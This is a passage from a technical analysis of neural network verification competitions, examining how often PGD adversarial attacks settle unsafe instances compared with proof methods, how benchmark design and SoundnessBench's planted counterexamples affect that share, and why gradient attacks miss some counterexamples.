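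A time limit keeps c constant, but a faster machine completes more restarts and may find counterexamples that a slower one misses. A tool can convert the time limit into a number of rounds by timing its first few steps. If one round of steps takes 0.05 seconds and the attack is allowed 5 seconds, it can run 100 rounds.

α,β-CROWN's settings use both units. For ACAS Xu, the number of restarts determines the length of the main attack, while the late attacks start after 80 seconds, or 69% of the limit. On safenlp, with its 20-second limit, the same setting would never take effect. Expressing the delay as a fraction of the limit would avoid this.

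NeuralSAT's times on collins_rul_cnn also suggest that it may repeat a stage of fixed length. Nearly all its proofs took about 4, 7 or 11 seconds, as if a stage of three to four seconds had run once, twice or three times.

### Tuning for each benchmark

The organisers let teams tune their tools for each benchmark. Brix and colleagues note that in practice teams can also tune for each network, because a tool can recognise a network from its statistics. Since 2022, benchmark designers have had to randomise the instances, so teams tune on examples that are similar but not identical to the final ones.

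A team can therefore estimate q in advance, but it needs enough examples. If an attack finds no counterexample in 20 sample instances, q is below 14% with 95% confidence, so it could still exceed the 9% break-even share from the first example. Ruling that out would take 31 samples without a counterexample.

People who use a verifier on their own networks usually have no such preparation. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) took these users' point of view in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*. They ran eight complete verifiers with default settings on 79 image classifiers, using about one GPU year and 16 CPU years. They chose defaults because most verifiers have dozens of settings, or call solvers that do, and tuning them takes expertise and computing time. Brix and colleagues also warn that performance can vary significantly with settings, and Ladner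 and colleagues list reducing the amount of tuning among ideas for future competitions.

No verifier was best on every instance. At least one of the three GPU verifiers solved 2,308 digit instances with ReLU networks, but only 948 of these were solved by all three. König and colleagues see such differences as a reason to use *algorithm portfolios*, which either run several methods in parallel or use a statistical model to choose one for each instance.

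Both approaches could also apply to the split between attack and proof. A model could use the network and the specification to estimate how likely the attack is to succeed, and the verifier would attack first only if that probability exceeded the break-even share. This would help most on mixed sets of instances, where a single value of q doesn't reflect the large differences between instances.

Running the attack and the proof in parallel needs no prediction. Suppose each gets half of the hardware, and the proof gets all of it once the attack has failed. An unsafe instance that the attack settles then takes 2a seconds instead of a. A safe instance whose proof takes S seconds on the full hardware takes 2S if S is shorter than c, and c + S otherwise, while attacking first always takes c + S. With a = 1, c = 6 and S = 0.5, running them in parallel takes one second longer on the unsafe instance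 and saves 5.5 seconds on the safe one. For proofs longer than 6 seconds, the two arrangements take equally long. This assumes that both methods fit in memory together and run at exactly half speed, which may not be true on a GPU.

### Automatic configuration and early termination

*Automated Algorithm Configuration of α,β-CROWN* (Kaulen and Hoos, 2026) addresses how to choose the verifier's settings. In automatic configuration, a program tries many combinations of settings on training instances and keeps the one that performs best. When the attack runs and how long it lasts are natural settings to include in this search.

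The outcome depends on what the program optimises. If it minimises average running time, shortening an attack that often fails can help. If it maximises the number of instances solved within the limit, six wasted seconds matter only when they make a proof time out. The best settings for the competition may therefore waste time for a user who pays by the hour for computing.

For that user, proofs that never finish may take up the most time. To build his benchmark of robustly trained classifiers, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 instances and stopped each run after 1,000 seconds. Ladner and colleagues report that 2,994 runs reached this limit, using about 832 hours without producing an answer. Running a 6-second attack on every instance would have taken only 100 hours, even if every attack had failed.

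In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-Based Neural Network Verification* (2025), Kaulen, König and Hoos study how to end such runs sooner. Stopping every run after 100 seconds would have saved about 748 of the 832 hours, but it would also have lost every instance that α,β-CROWN settled between 100 and 1,000 seconds. While the verifier is running, a dynamic rule has to tell these instances from the ones that will time out. Stopping early gains nothing in the competition, because a tool can't transfer unused seconds to another instance, but a user with a fixed computing budget can use them elsewhere, for example for a longer attack on the instances where the proof stage was stopped.

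## How many unsafe instances do attacks settle on their own?

In the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, a plain PGD attack found 1,007 counterexamples. The winner, α,β-CROWN, found 1,182 using all its methods, so the attack alone found about 85% as many. This figure depends heavily on which instances the benchmark designers chose, and it only approximates the share of all unsafe instances, because nobody knows how many there are.

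### SuperSimple as a measure of PGD

Most competition results don't show how many unsafe instances attacks settle on their own, because a tool's total includes counterexamples from both its attack and branch and bound. SuperSimple is an exception because PGD is its only way to find a counterexample.

The table lists every regular benchmark on which α,β-CROWN found a counterexample. The counts come from Ladner and colleagues, and the shares are calculated from them. A dash means the tool has no listed result. The last column shows n2v, which also uses PGD but has other ways to find counterexamples.

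| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple | SuperSimple's share | n2v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safenlp | 1,080 | 662 | 662 | 100% | 644 |
| cora | 180 | 127 | 126 | 99% | 126 |
| sat_relu | 100 | 50 | 34 | 68% | 50 |
| acasxu | 186 | 47 | 38 | 81% | 38 |
| soundnessbench | 60 | 45 | 0 | 0% | 14 |
| tinyimagenet | 200 | 38 | 35 | 92% | 35 |
| cifar100 | 200 | 33 | 33 | 100% | 32 |
| malbeware | 150 | 29 | 29 | 100% | 20 |
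| relusplitter | 120 | 24 | 24 | 100% | 24 |
| challenging_certified_training | 60 | 11 | 11 | 100% | 4 |
| dist_shift | 72 | 8 | 8 | 100% | 8 |
| cersyve | 12 | 6 | 6 | 100% | 6 |
| ml4acopf | 69 | 6 | 0 | 0% | 3 |
| linearizenn | 60 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| **These 14 benchmarks** | 2,549 | 1,087 | 1,007 | 93% | 1,005 |
| traffic_signs_recognition | 45 | 36 | – | – | – |
| collins_rul_cnn | 62 | 17 | – | – | 17 |
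| cgan | 21 | 12 | – | – | 6 |
| lsnc_relu | 80 | 12 | – | – | – |
| tllverifybench | 32 | 12 | – | – | 12 |
| metaroom | 100 | 6 | – | – | 5 |
| **All 20 benchmarks** | 2,889 | 1,182 | 1,007 | 85% | 1,045 |

On the other four regular benchmarks (nn4sys, vggnet16, vit and yolo), no tool found a counterexample.

The 85% figure counts SuperSimple's missing results as failures. On the 14 benchmarks where both tools have results, the share is 93%. The sentence-classifier benchmark, safenlp, accounts for 662 of the counterexamples for each tool. Without it, SuperSimple found 345 of 425, or 81%. Weighting all 14 benchmarks equally, as the competition's scoring does, also gives an average of 81%.

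Results varied sharply by benchmark. SuperSimple found as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN on eight of the 14 benchmarks and none on two. It fell short by 80 in total: 45 on soundnessbench, 16 on sat_relu, 9 on ACAS Xu, 6 on ml4acopf, 3 on tinyimagenet and 1 on cora. The soundnessbench and ml4acopf instances were designed to be hard for PGD. Excluding those two benchmarks and safenlp, SuperSimple found 345 of 374 counterexamples, or 92%.

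### The true number of unsafe instances

α,β-CROWN's total is not the number of unsafe instances, because it missed some too. Vibecheck, the runner-up, found 39 counterexamples on tinyimagenet, one more than α,β-CROWN. On challenging_certified_training, the set of robustly trained image classifiers that Kaulen proposed, both tools found 11, but the list of run times includes one that only Vibecheck found. That benchmark therefore has at least 12 unsafe instances, and SuperSimple's share is at most 11 of 12, not 100%.

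α,β-CROWN settled every instance in eight of the 14 benchmarks: acasxu, cersyve, dist_shift, linearizenn, malbeware, relusplitter, safenlp and sat_relu. The number of unsafe instances in these benchmarks is therefore known, provided that its proofs are correct. There are 827, and SuperSimple settled 802 of them, or 97%. Excluding safenlp, it settled 140 of 165, or 85%.

On the other six benchmarks, α,β-CROWN left 115 instances without a correct answer, most of them image instances: 40 in cifar100, 28 in cora, 23 in tinyimagenet and 22 in challenging_certified_training. Any of these could be unsafe, so SuperSimple's true share on the 14 benchmarks is between 84% (if all 115 are unsafe, for a total of 1,202 unsafe instances) and 93% (if none are).

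The true share may well be below 93%, because people usually learn that an instance on a large image classifier is unsafe when an attack finds a counterexample. An unsafe instance that defeats every attack is likely to stay undecided, so it doesn't lower the attack's measured share. On cifar100, SuperSimple found all 33 known counterexamples. If ten of the 40 undecided instances were unsafe, its share would fall from 100% to 77%.

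### SuperSimple's missing results

SuperSimple entered every benchmark but has no listed result on eight. α,β-CROWN found a total of 95 counterexamples across six of them and none on the other two. According to Ladner and colleagues, the tables leave out a tool's result on a benchmark if the tool timed out on every instance.

A weak attack probably doesn't explain SuperSimple's results on tllverifybench and collins_rul_cnn, where SobolBox and n2v both found every known counterexample. A PGD attack that ran properly would probably have found at least some of them. SuperSimple may have been unable to load the networks, or may have run too slowly on them.

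n2v's results give a rough idea of how many counterexamples SuperSimple might have found on some of the benchmarks where it has no results. n2v found 40 of the 47 counterexamples on cgan, collins_rul_cnn, metaroom and tllverifybench. If SuperSimple had also found 40, its total would have been 1,047, or 89% of α,β-CROWN's. The remaining 48 counterexamples are on lsnc_relu and traffic_signs_recognition, where n2v has no results either. Even established tools had trouble with the traffic-sign networks, whose weights and internal signals are mostly limited to +1 and −1. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples there, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT 1.

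### What a second PGD tool adds

n2v found 1,045 counterexamples over the whole track, or 88% of α,β-CROWN's total. Some may not come from PGD, because n2v can also compute the exact set of a network's outputs, which can reveal a counterexample. On ACAS Xu, the run times suggest that PGD found all of them. Each took less than 0.3 seconds, while n2v's fastest proof took about 2.4 seconds.

On the 14 benchmarks with SuperSimple results, the two tools have almost the same total, 1,005 and 1,007, but their results differ by benchmark. SuperSimple found 35 more unsafe instances on safenlp, malbeware, challenging_certified_training and cifar100 combined, while n2v found 33 more on sat_relu, soundnessbench and ml4acopf combined. On ACAS Xu, each found 38 of 47, but the run times show that each found three that the other missed, so together they found 41.

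PGD's results depend on how it is implemented. On challenging_certified_training, SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples on a machine without a GPU, while n2v found 4 on a machine with a GPU. Differences in steps, restarts, loss or the time allowed for the attack could cause such a gap.

It is less clear why n2v led on sat_relu and soundnessbench. It proved no safe instance on either benchmark, so its exact analysis probably didn't finish on many instances, and its counterexamples more likely came from PGD. SuperSimple's count of 34 on sat_relu may also understate how well its attack did. The organisers penalised 14 more of its answers there, and if these were counterexamples that failed validation because of rounding, the attack reached 48 of 50.

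The share rises when SuperSimple is combined with SobolBox, which also has no proof method that could produce a counterexample. Taking the better of the two tools' results on each benchmark gives 1,072 counterexamples, 91% of α,β-CROWN's total. Of the 110 still missing, 48 are on the two benchmarks where neither tool has results, and 45 are on soundnessbench.

A better-tuned attack could settle more unsafe instances than SuperSimple. α,β-CROWN's run times on ACAS Xu suggest that it found all 47 counterexamples there with little or no branch and bound, so SuperSimple's share is closer to a lower limit than an upper limit on what attacks can achieve.

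### Would the proof stage have found them anyway?

An attack may settle an instance that the proof stage would have settled a little later. In that case, the attack saves time but doesn't increase the number of instances settled.

The results of CORA and nnenum give some indication of how often this happens. Both tools compute sets that contain a network's outputs, and their competition descriptions mention no attack. (CORA's team also proposed a benchmark of the same name, written here as "cora".) The comparison is imperfect because developers sometimes leave attacks out of these descriptions and the tools ran on different hardware.

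| Benchmark | Known unsafe | SuperSimple | CORA | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acasxu | 47 | 38 | 47 | 44 |
| safenlp | 662 | 662 | 639 | 579 |
| cora | 127 | 126 | 119 | 1 |
| malbeware | 29 | 29 | 10 | 8 |

On ACAS Xu, both tools found more counterexamples than SuperSimple. The ACAS Xu networks are small enough for a verifier to divide the input region into pieces and check each one, so a verifier without an attack would lose few answers there. The safenlp networks are also small, and even nnenum found 87% of that benchmark's counterexamples.

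The results are different on benchmarks with larger inputs, such as malbeware, which contains networks that classify malware from about 4,000 input values. SuperSimple found all 29 counterexamples there, nearly three times as many as CORA. SuperSimple also found 33 counterexamples on cifar100 and 35 on tinyimagenet. CORA entered both benchmarks but has no listed result on either. On benchmarks like these, a verifier without a good attack is likely to run out of time on many unsafe instances.

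### How filtering changes the share

Benchmark designers rarely sample instances at random. They often remove easy ones, and their definition of "easy" determines how much an attack can contribute.

Suppose a designer begins with 1,000 images. A quick bounding pass proves 700 safe, another 240 are safe but harder to prove, and PGD can break the remaining 60. PGD settles 6% of the original set. If the designer removes the 700 easy proofs, the same attack on the same network settles 60 of 300, or 20%. If the designer also removes the 60 that PGD can break, the attack settles none.

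Ladner and colleagues report that when the α,β-CROWN team designed cifar100, they dropped images that plain CROWN could verify but kept a small proportion with adversarial examples, around 18%, to help expose unsound verifiers. In the 2026 results, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 33 of the 200 instances (16.5%). The team treated tinyimagenet similarly, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 19% of its instances. PGD's strong performance on these benchmarks is unsurprising, because the designers already knew of adversarial examples when they chose the images.

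For vit, which consists of small vision transformers, the same team discarded images that a CROWN-like method could easily verify and images that PGD could break with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts. It then kept 100 random instances for each of two networks. In 2026, no tool found a counterexample for any of the 200 instances.

By the restart formula, an unsafe instance on which each restart has a 0.46% chance of success would pass this filter only 1% of the time, because all 1,000 restarts would have to fail. Most unsafe instances that pass should therefore have an even lower success rate, or a rate of zero. Even at 0.46%, the 64 restarts in the MathWorks defaults would succeed only about a quarter of the time. An attack stage that uses the same kind of PGD with fewer than 1,000 restarts is therefore likely to waste time on nearly every vit instance.

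The filter also removes a way to catch wrong proofs. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, answered "unsat" on all 200 instances and got full marks, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123 safe. No tool found a counterexample. ACT's answers may all be right, but the results don't independently confirm them. The benchmark's designers warn that this version may not reveal soundness problems, because they removed most instances with adversarial examples.

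The networks in the ml4acopf benchmark predict how power should flow through an electricity grid, and the specifications limit how far a prediction may violate physical and operating constraints. The designers used PGD to set the difficulty of the whole benchmark, adjusting the size of the input changes and the permitted violation based on whether PGD could easily find a counterexample. With their fixed random seed, the final benchmark resists their simple PGD attack.

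SuperSimple found no counterexamples, which fits this design. But n2v, NNV, NeuralSAT and SobolBox each found three, and α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each found six, so the designers' attack was evidently too weak to rule out every unsafe instance. Resisting one simple attack with one seed is also a much weaker test than surviving 1,000 restarts. An attack with a different loss or different starting points might succeed where theirs failed.

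### Selection by run time

Kaulen selected the instances of challenging_certified_training by how long α,β-CROWN took to settle them. For each of six networks, he chose two instances that took up to 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100, three that took 100 to 1,000, and three still undecided after 1,000. An unsafe instance that an attack settles in a few seconds must be in the fastest group, which makes up 12 of the 60 instances.

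The benchmark can be compared with the 60,000 runs from which he selected it. The networks classified the image correctly in 36,694 of them, and α,β-CROWN proved 25,257 of these safe and timed out on 2,994. That leaves 8,443 that it must have found unsafe, or 23% of the correctly classified images. (This calculation assumes that the timeouts all concern correctly classified images. A misclassified image is already a counterexample, so it shouldn't take 1,000 seconds.)

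In the benchmark, α,β-CROWN found 11 of 60 instances unsafe, or 18%. The benchmark differs more from the full collection in its share of hard instances. Runs that reached the 1,000-second limit make up 5% of the full collection but 30% of the benchmark. A user who verifies a whole test set therefore faces a far smaller share of these instances than the benchmark contains.

The unsafe share also varied between the networks. For the two trained on small colour photographs with pixel changes of up to 8/255, 36% and 38% of the correctly classified images were unsafe, compared with 13% for both networks with changes of up to 2/255. A larger allowed region can only make counterexamples more common for a given network, but these are different networks, so their training may account for part of the difference.

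### Instances built to order

Some designers construct their instances, as in sat_relu, so they can directly influence how many are unsafe. In soundnessbench, the designers planted counterexamples that standard attacks such as PGD should struggle to find. PGD settles a low share of the unsafe instances there by design, so that share is weak evidence of how PGD performs on ordinary networks.

In Tllverifybench, the number of unsafe instances depends on chance, because each property requires an output to stay on one side of a random threshold. Suppose the output ranges from −1 to 3. If the threshold is 2, the property is violated whichever side it requires, because the output takes values on both sides. If the threshold is 5, the property "at most 5" holds for every input and "at least 5" fails for every input.

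The required side is also random. If the number falls inside the range about half the time, as the designer intended, half of the instances should be unsafe for that reason. Another quarter should be unsafe because the number is outside the range and the property requires the wrong side. The designer therefore describes the benchmark as biased towards instances with counterexamples. In 2026, however, only 12 of the 32 instances were unsafe, half the expected 24. The even chance was only approximate, and it doesn't seem to have held for these instances.

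Relusplitter makes proofs harder but leaves the counterexamples as they are. Its designers take an existing instance and rewrite the network so that it computes the same function with more undecided ReLUs. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, then

x = ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x) + 0.5.

The left side needs no ReLU that could be either active or inactive. The right side has two, which gives branch and bound more cases to consider. Both sides have the same value and, except at x = 0.5, the same slope, so PGD takes the same steps on either version, apart from rounding.

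SuperSimple and n2v both found all 24 known counterexamples on relusplitter. Of the 96 safe instances, SuperSimple proved 28 and n2v only 9.

Safenlp has many counterexamples because of how its designers constructed the input regions. They rewrote each sentence in several ways that keep its meaning, converted every version into 30 numbers, and took the smallest box that contains all of them. Such a box also contains many combinations of numbers that match none of the rewritten sentences, and the network must still classify them all as positive. Although the designers trained the networks against PGD inside these boxes, 662 of the 1,080 instances are unsafe.

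The competition's smaller extended track includes three benchmarks in which every instance is unsafe. One has 50 instances that test whether ACAS Xu networks respond consistently to changes in an input, another has 50 that use a network called smart_turn_multimodal, and the third has 6 from Collins Aerospace. A good enough attack could get full marks on all three without proving anything. SuperSimple has no listed results in this track.

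### What an attack is worth in the competition

SuperSimple settled 30% of the 3,373 instances in the regular track by finding counterexamples. Excluding the safenlp benchmark, it settled 345 of 2,293 this way, or 15%. Most instances are safe or undecided, so even an attack that finds nearly every counterexample leaves most of them to the proof stage.

The scoring reduces the attack's contribution further, because safenlp supplies two thirds of SuperSimple's counterexamples but carries no more weight than a benchmark with 12 instances. If SuperSimple had submitted only its counterexamples, it would have scored about 336 points instead of 665. The attack found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner, α,β-CROWN, but would have earned only 14% of its 2,344 points. About a quarter of the 336 points come from the cora benchmark, where 127 of 180 instances are known to be unsafe.

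### Has the share changed since 2021?

Only the ACAS Xu results can be compared reasonably directly over time, because the competition still uses the same ten properties and 45 networks. The best tools reported 47 violations in both 2021 and 2026. PGD found 41 of them (87%) in 2021, when DNNF ran it, and 38 (81%) in 2026.

This difference is too small to indicate a decline. SuperSimple and n2v both use PGD and already disagree on six ACAS Xu instances. Some of DNNF's 41, which nobody had to check, may also have been wrong. There is no sign that plain PGD has become much better or worse on this benchmark.

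CGDTest, the other attack-only entry, came fifth in 2022, but its rank doesn't show what share of unsafe instances it settled because it also reflects that year's speed bonus. SuperSimple's 2026 rank isn't comparable with CGDTest's, since the 2026 scoring had no speed bonus and SuperSimple earned some of its points from proofs.

Counterexample totals from a year's competition don't help us count the unsafe instances that attacks settle on their own unless one of the entrants only runs attacks. In 2025, none of the seven ranked tools relied on PGD alone. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN found 1,082 counterexamples in that year's regular track, NeuralSAT found 1,055 and PyRAT found 1,018, but they don't separate those found by attacks from those found in proof stages.

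All 16 benchmarks from the 2025 regular track returned in 2026, along with eight others, though some instances differed. On those 16, α,β-CROWN found 1,093 counterexamples in 2026, 11 more than in 2025. SuperSimple found 972 of them, or 89%, compared with 85% on the full 2026 track, so the choice of benchmarks alone can change this share by several percentage points.

A tool's total can also change for reasons mostly unrelated to its search method. NNV found 354 counterexamples in the 2025 regular track and 942 on the same 16 benchmarks in 2026, though its developers described its initial search in the same words both years. They may have changed the number of samples, fixed faults, or improved how NNV writes its counterexamples. To measure whether attacks are improving, the organisers would have to run the same attack every year on a fixed set of instances, with the same limits on time and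 restarts.

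## Which unsafe instances do attacks miss, and why?

On the benchmarks where both tools have results, SuperSimple's PGD attack found 80 fewer counterexamples than α,β-CROWN. Some of the counterexamples it missed are hard for any gradient attack to find because of how the network or the specification behaves. It probably missed others only because it was short or poorly tuned, and the competition results don't always show which explanation applies.

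An early example appears in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. The input is an image of a handwritten eight, and each pixel may change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. PGD ran for 200 steps from each of 10 random starts, and the network still classified the worst image it found as an eight. An exhaustive search then found an allowed image that the network classified as a two. (The exact solver in the paper uses mixed-integer programming, which in the worst case tries every combination of ReLU states.)

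The paper uses this example to show that PGD can miss violations even on small convolutional networks, but the counterexample may not have been especially hard to find. If each restart had a 20% chance of success, all ten would still fail about 11% of the time.

### When the slope leads the wrong way

Random sampling depends on how much of the region violates the property. A gradient attack depends on how many starting points lead to a violation, which can be a very different number. Consider the margin

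m(x) = min( |x − 0.3| + 0.1, 10·|x − 0.9| − 0.05 )

for x between 0 and 1. It has a wide valley around 0.3, where the margin never falls below 0.1, and a narrow one around 0.9, where it falls to −0.05. All the counterexamples lie between 0.895 and 0.905, so a random sample hits one with probability 1%. PGD with small enough steps reaches them from any start above about 0.83, which is 17% of the interval. The other 83% of starts slide into the wide valley and stay there.

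A small violating region is therefore not always hard for PGD to find. It is hard to find when few starting points lead to it or when PGD's steps are too long to land in it.

The slope can also vanish, as it does for the toy f below 0.9. The 2018 paper mentions defences that obscure the gradients PGD relies on, and notes that stronger attacks easily break them. These defences don't remove the counterexamples, but they leave PGD without a slope to follow. A poor choice of loss can cause misses too, as Al-Najjar and Jelasity's comparison of cross-entropy with DLR showed.

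### How SoundnessBench hides counterexamples

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to have counterexamples that PGD can't find, in order to catch verifiers that "prove" unsafe instances safe. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported that every instance of the vit benchmark was safe, and no participant found a counterexample. Marabou's claims later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

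Their method has four steps.

1. **Create the data.** Each network gets 20 random inputs with values between −1 and 1, and each input gets one of two labels at random. The allowed region lets every value change by up to ε, which is 0.2 or 0.5. No two regions overlap.
2. **Plant the counterexamples.** For ten of the inputs, Zhou and colleagues choose a random point in the region and give it the wrong label. Every value changes by 98% to 100% of ε, so the point lies close to a corner. The other ten inputs get no planted point, so that developers can't assume every instance is unsafe.
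3. **Train the network.** One loss makes the network misclassify the planted points, and another makes it classify the rest of each region correctly.
4. **Filter.** They attack the finished network with PGD, using 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack. They keep a planted counterexample only if all these attacks fail.

For each planted point, the first loss is

max( 0, correct score − wrong score + 0.01 ).

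The loss reaches zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01, so minimizing it doesn't require a larger lead. Training with ordinary cross-entropy would keep increasing the lead, which would make the point easier for an attack to find.

The second loss comes from *adversarial training*. In every epoch, PGD attacks the current network with up to 150 restarts of 150 steps. The network then trains to classify the resulting inputs correctly, which raises the margin at those inputs. Over 5,000 epochs, this tends to remove the slopes that would lead PGD to a violation.

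The two losses conflict, and correcting the newest attack results often makes the network fail on earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore train on the results from the last 300 epochs together. They tested this and the capped loss on four settings of one convolutional architecture, with five training runs for each. With the capped loss, an average of 7.4 out of 10 counterexamples stayed hidden, compared with 0.7 without it. When they kept results from only the latest epoch or the last ten, none stayed hidden.

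The full benchmark has 26 networks with ten planted points each. Of these 260 points, 206 passed the filter. The number that passed per network ranged from zero, for one network with average pooling, to all ten, for ten networks.

### How small the hidden regions are

Zhou and colleagues used PGD to estimate how far the planted counterexamples are from the nearest correctly classified input. The mean distance was 0.00026 on an average-pooling network with 25 inputs and ε = 0.5, and 0.00073 on a vision transformer with 75 inputs and ε = 0.2.

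On the first network, each input ranges over an interval of width 1. A cube that extends 0.00026 from its centre along each axis fills about 10⁻⁸² of the input region's volume. The violating region may extend much further in some directions, but if it doesn't, random sampling has little chance of finding it.

PGD can also easily step over the violation. With the MathWorks defaults, its final step is still about 4.6% of each input's range, or 0.046 here, which is nearly 90 times the width of the cube. Trying the corners may not work either, because each coordinate of a planted point can be up to 0.01 from the corner, far more than 0.00026.

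### What verifiers found

Zhou and colleagues gave four verifiers 100 seconds per instance. They tested α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT with two kinds of branch and bound, one that splits on neurons and one that splits the input region. The following counts are calculated from the average percentages they report for each architecture.

| Networks | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN, neurons | α,β-CROWN, inputs | NeuralSAT, neurons | NeuralSAT, inputs |
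|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling | 20 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Sigmoid activations | 11 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Fully connected, 4 hidden | 18 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Fully connected, 5 hidden | 13 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| All others | 144 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 206 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 10 |

PyRAT found none. Even with branch and bound, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT found at most about 5% of the hidden counterexamples.

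Some of these finds probably came from an ordinary attack. Zhou and colleagues reran α,β-CROWN with five random seeds on an average-pooling network, and it falsified between 55.6% and 66.7% of the unsafe instances. They attribute the variation to the random starts of its PGD attack. If so, α,β-CROWN's PGD found counterexamples that Zhou and colleagues' own PGD had missed with 1,000 restarts. More restarts are unlikely to explain the difference, since few attack stages use that many, and a different loss or step size is more plausible. The "hidden" counterexamples are therefore hidden only from the attacks used in the filter, and another version of PGD may still find them.

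The benchmark exposed wrong proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported unsafe average-pooling instances as safe because a library they share assumed that pooling windows never overlap or leave gaps. The library's developers fixed the fault after receiving the test cases. The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly reported as safe all ten unsafe instances of one network with tanh activations and 19 of the 20 unsafe instances of the vision transformers.

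Smaller faults in a verifier may go undetected. In another test, Zhou and colleagues made the two verifiers discard random subproblems during branch and bound. The first wrong proof appeared only when a verifier discarded roughly 40% of the new subproblems in every round.

### SoundnessBench in the 2026 competition

The α,β-CROWN team proposed the edition used in the 2026 competition. It has 60 instances on two simple networks, one feedforward and one residual, and an average time limit of 150 seconds. Ladner and colleagues report these results.

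| Tool | Counterexamples | Proofs | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 45 | 14 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 39 | 14 | 0 |
| n2v | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 7 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 0 |

Five tools proved exactly 14 instances, so the other 46 are probably all unsafe. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of them, a far higher share than in the 2024 experiments.

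Ladner and colleagues don't say which methods produced the two high counts. One possibility is mixed-integer programming, an exact method that α,β-CROWN uses on smaller networks and that is also on Vibecheck's list of methods. It can find a counterexample without following a gradient, so adversarial training gives no protection against it. Branch and bound could also explain the counts, but PyRAT and NeuralSAT use it too and found far fewer unsafe instances.

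A better attack could also explain much of the result. n2v probably found its 14 with PGD, so a gradient attack can reach some of the counterexamples even though SuperSimple found none. The α,β-CROWN team also knew how its own benchmark hides counterexamples and could tune its tool to that. As far as the tool descriptions show, Vibecheck's team had no such advantage, but its tool still found 39. Running α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck without their initial attacks would show how many counterexamples the later stages find.

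### The power-grid networks

SuperSimple found none of the six known counterexamples on ml4acopf, a benchmark whose designers had tuned it to resist simple PGD. SuperSimple proved 17 instances safe there, so it could load and run at least some of the networks.

The networks' structure may add to the difficulty. The first part of each network predicts how power should flow and uses only ReLUs. The second part calculates how far the prediction violates the physical constraints, using sines, cosines, squares and sigmoids. Sines and cosines rise and fall repeatedly, so they can create many local minima that contain no violation.

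As a sigmoid's input grows, its output approaches 1 and its slope approaches 0. PGD uses only the sign of the derivative, so a slope of 0.000001 is as useful as a slope of 1, but rounding can reduce the slope to 0. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid of 20 rounds to exactly 1. A program that computes the derivative as s(1 − s), where s is the sigmoid's output, then gets 0, and PGD gets no direction from that path.

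These explanations fit the network's design, but no published test has shown which are correct. SobolBox found three of the six known counterexamples without gradients, so at least half can be found without them. n2v, whose search uses PGD, also found three. SuperSimple's settings may explain some of its misses.

### Traffic signs and networks without gradients

The traffic-sign networks are *binarised*, meaning they restrict weights, internal values or both to +1 and −1. They do this with the sign function, whose derivative is 0 everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of successive layers, so a single sign layer between input and output makes the whole gradient 0. PGD then stays at its starting point, whatever the loss or step size, so each restart tests only one random point.

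A margin with one sign function shows the effect:

0.2 − 0.5·sign(x − 0.9).

The margin is 0.7 below x = 0.9 and −0.3 above, so it is flat at x = 0.5 and PGD can't move from there. People who train binarised networks face the same difficulty and often use a *straight-through estimator*. This keeps the sign function when computing the output but substitutes an artificial derivative, such as 1 near the jump, during backpropagation. The estimated slope of the margin is then −0.5, so with a step size of 0.25 PGD moves from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 1, where it finds a violation. The attack checks the result on the original network, so the artificial derivative can't produce a false counterexample.

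In 2026, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples on this benchmark, Vibecheck found 22 and PyRAT found 1. No tool proved any instance safe, and the other ten tools have no listed result. Ladner and colleagues do not report whether α,β-CROWN or Vibecheck used artificial derivatives, random search or another method.

The benchmark's designers chose three images for each of three networks and made five instances from each image, with pixel changes of up to 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15. Each region contains the smaller ones, so a counterexample for a change of 1 also works for the image's other four instances. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances, an average of four out of five per image. This high share suggests that violations are common at the larger radii, and that the main obstacle is finding a usable search direction.

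### When the conditions pull against each other

A specification can also combine output conditions that are easy to meet separately but hard to meet together. In sat_relu, one condition requires every clause of a logical formula to hold, and the other requires every input to be exactly 0 or 1.

For the formula "a or b", the first condition in the network construction described earlier falls short by 1 − a − b when a + b is below 1. The second falls short by a + b when both inputs are at most 0.5. An attack that tries to reduce the larger shortfall with step size 0.25 might start at a = 0.40 and b = 0.45.

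- The shortfalls are 0.15 and 0.85, so the attack targets the second condition and lowers both inputs, to 0.15 and 0.20.
- The shortfalls are now 0.65 and 0.35, so it targets the first condition and raises both inputs, back to 0.40 and 0.45.

The attack repeats these two steps until it runs out of time. Smaller steps don't help, because the attack then settles near a + b = 0.5, where both conditions fall short by 0.5. Adding the shortfalls, as DNNF does, doesn't help either, because their sum is exactly 1 throughout this part of the region, so the gradient is 0.

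A different starting point can avoid the problem. At a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, the first condition already holds and the second pushes a up and b down, so PGD reaches the counterexample a = 1, b = 0 in two steps. Such starting points should become rarer with more variables and clauses.

If the 14 answers the organisers penalised were near misses caused by rounding, SuperSimple's attack failed on only two of the 50 unsafe sat_relu instances. The benchmark therefore clearly illustrates conflicting conditions but is weak evidence of how often they make PGD fail.

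### The nine misses on ACAS Xu

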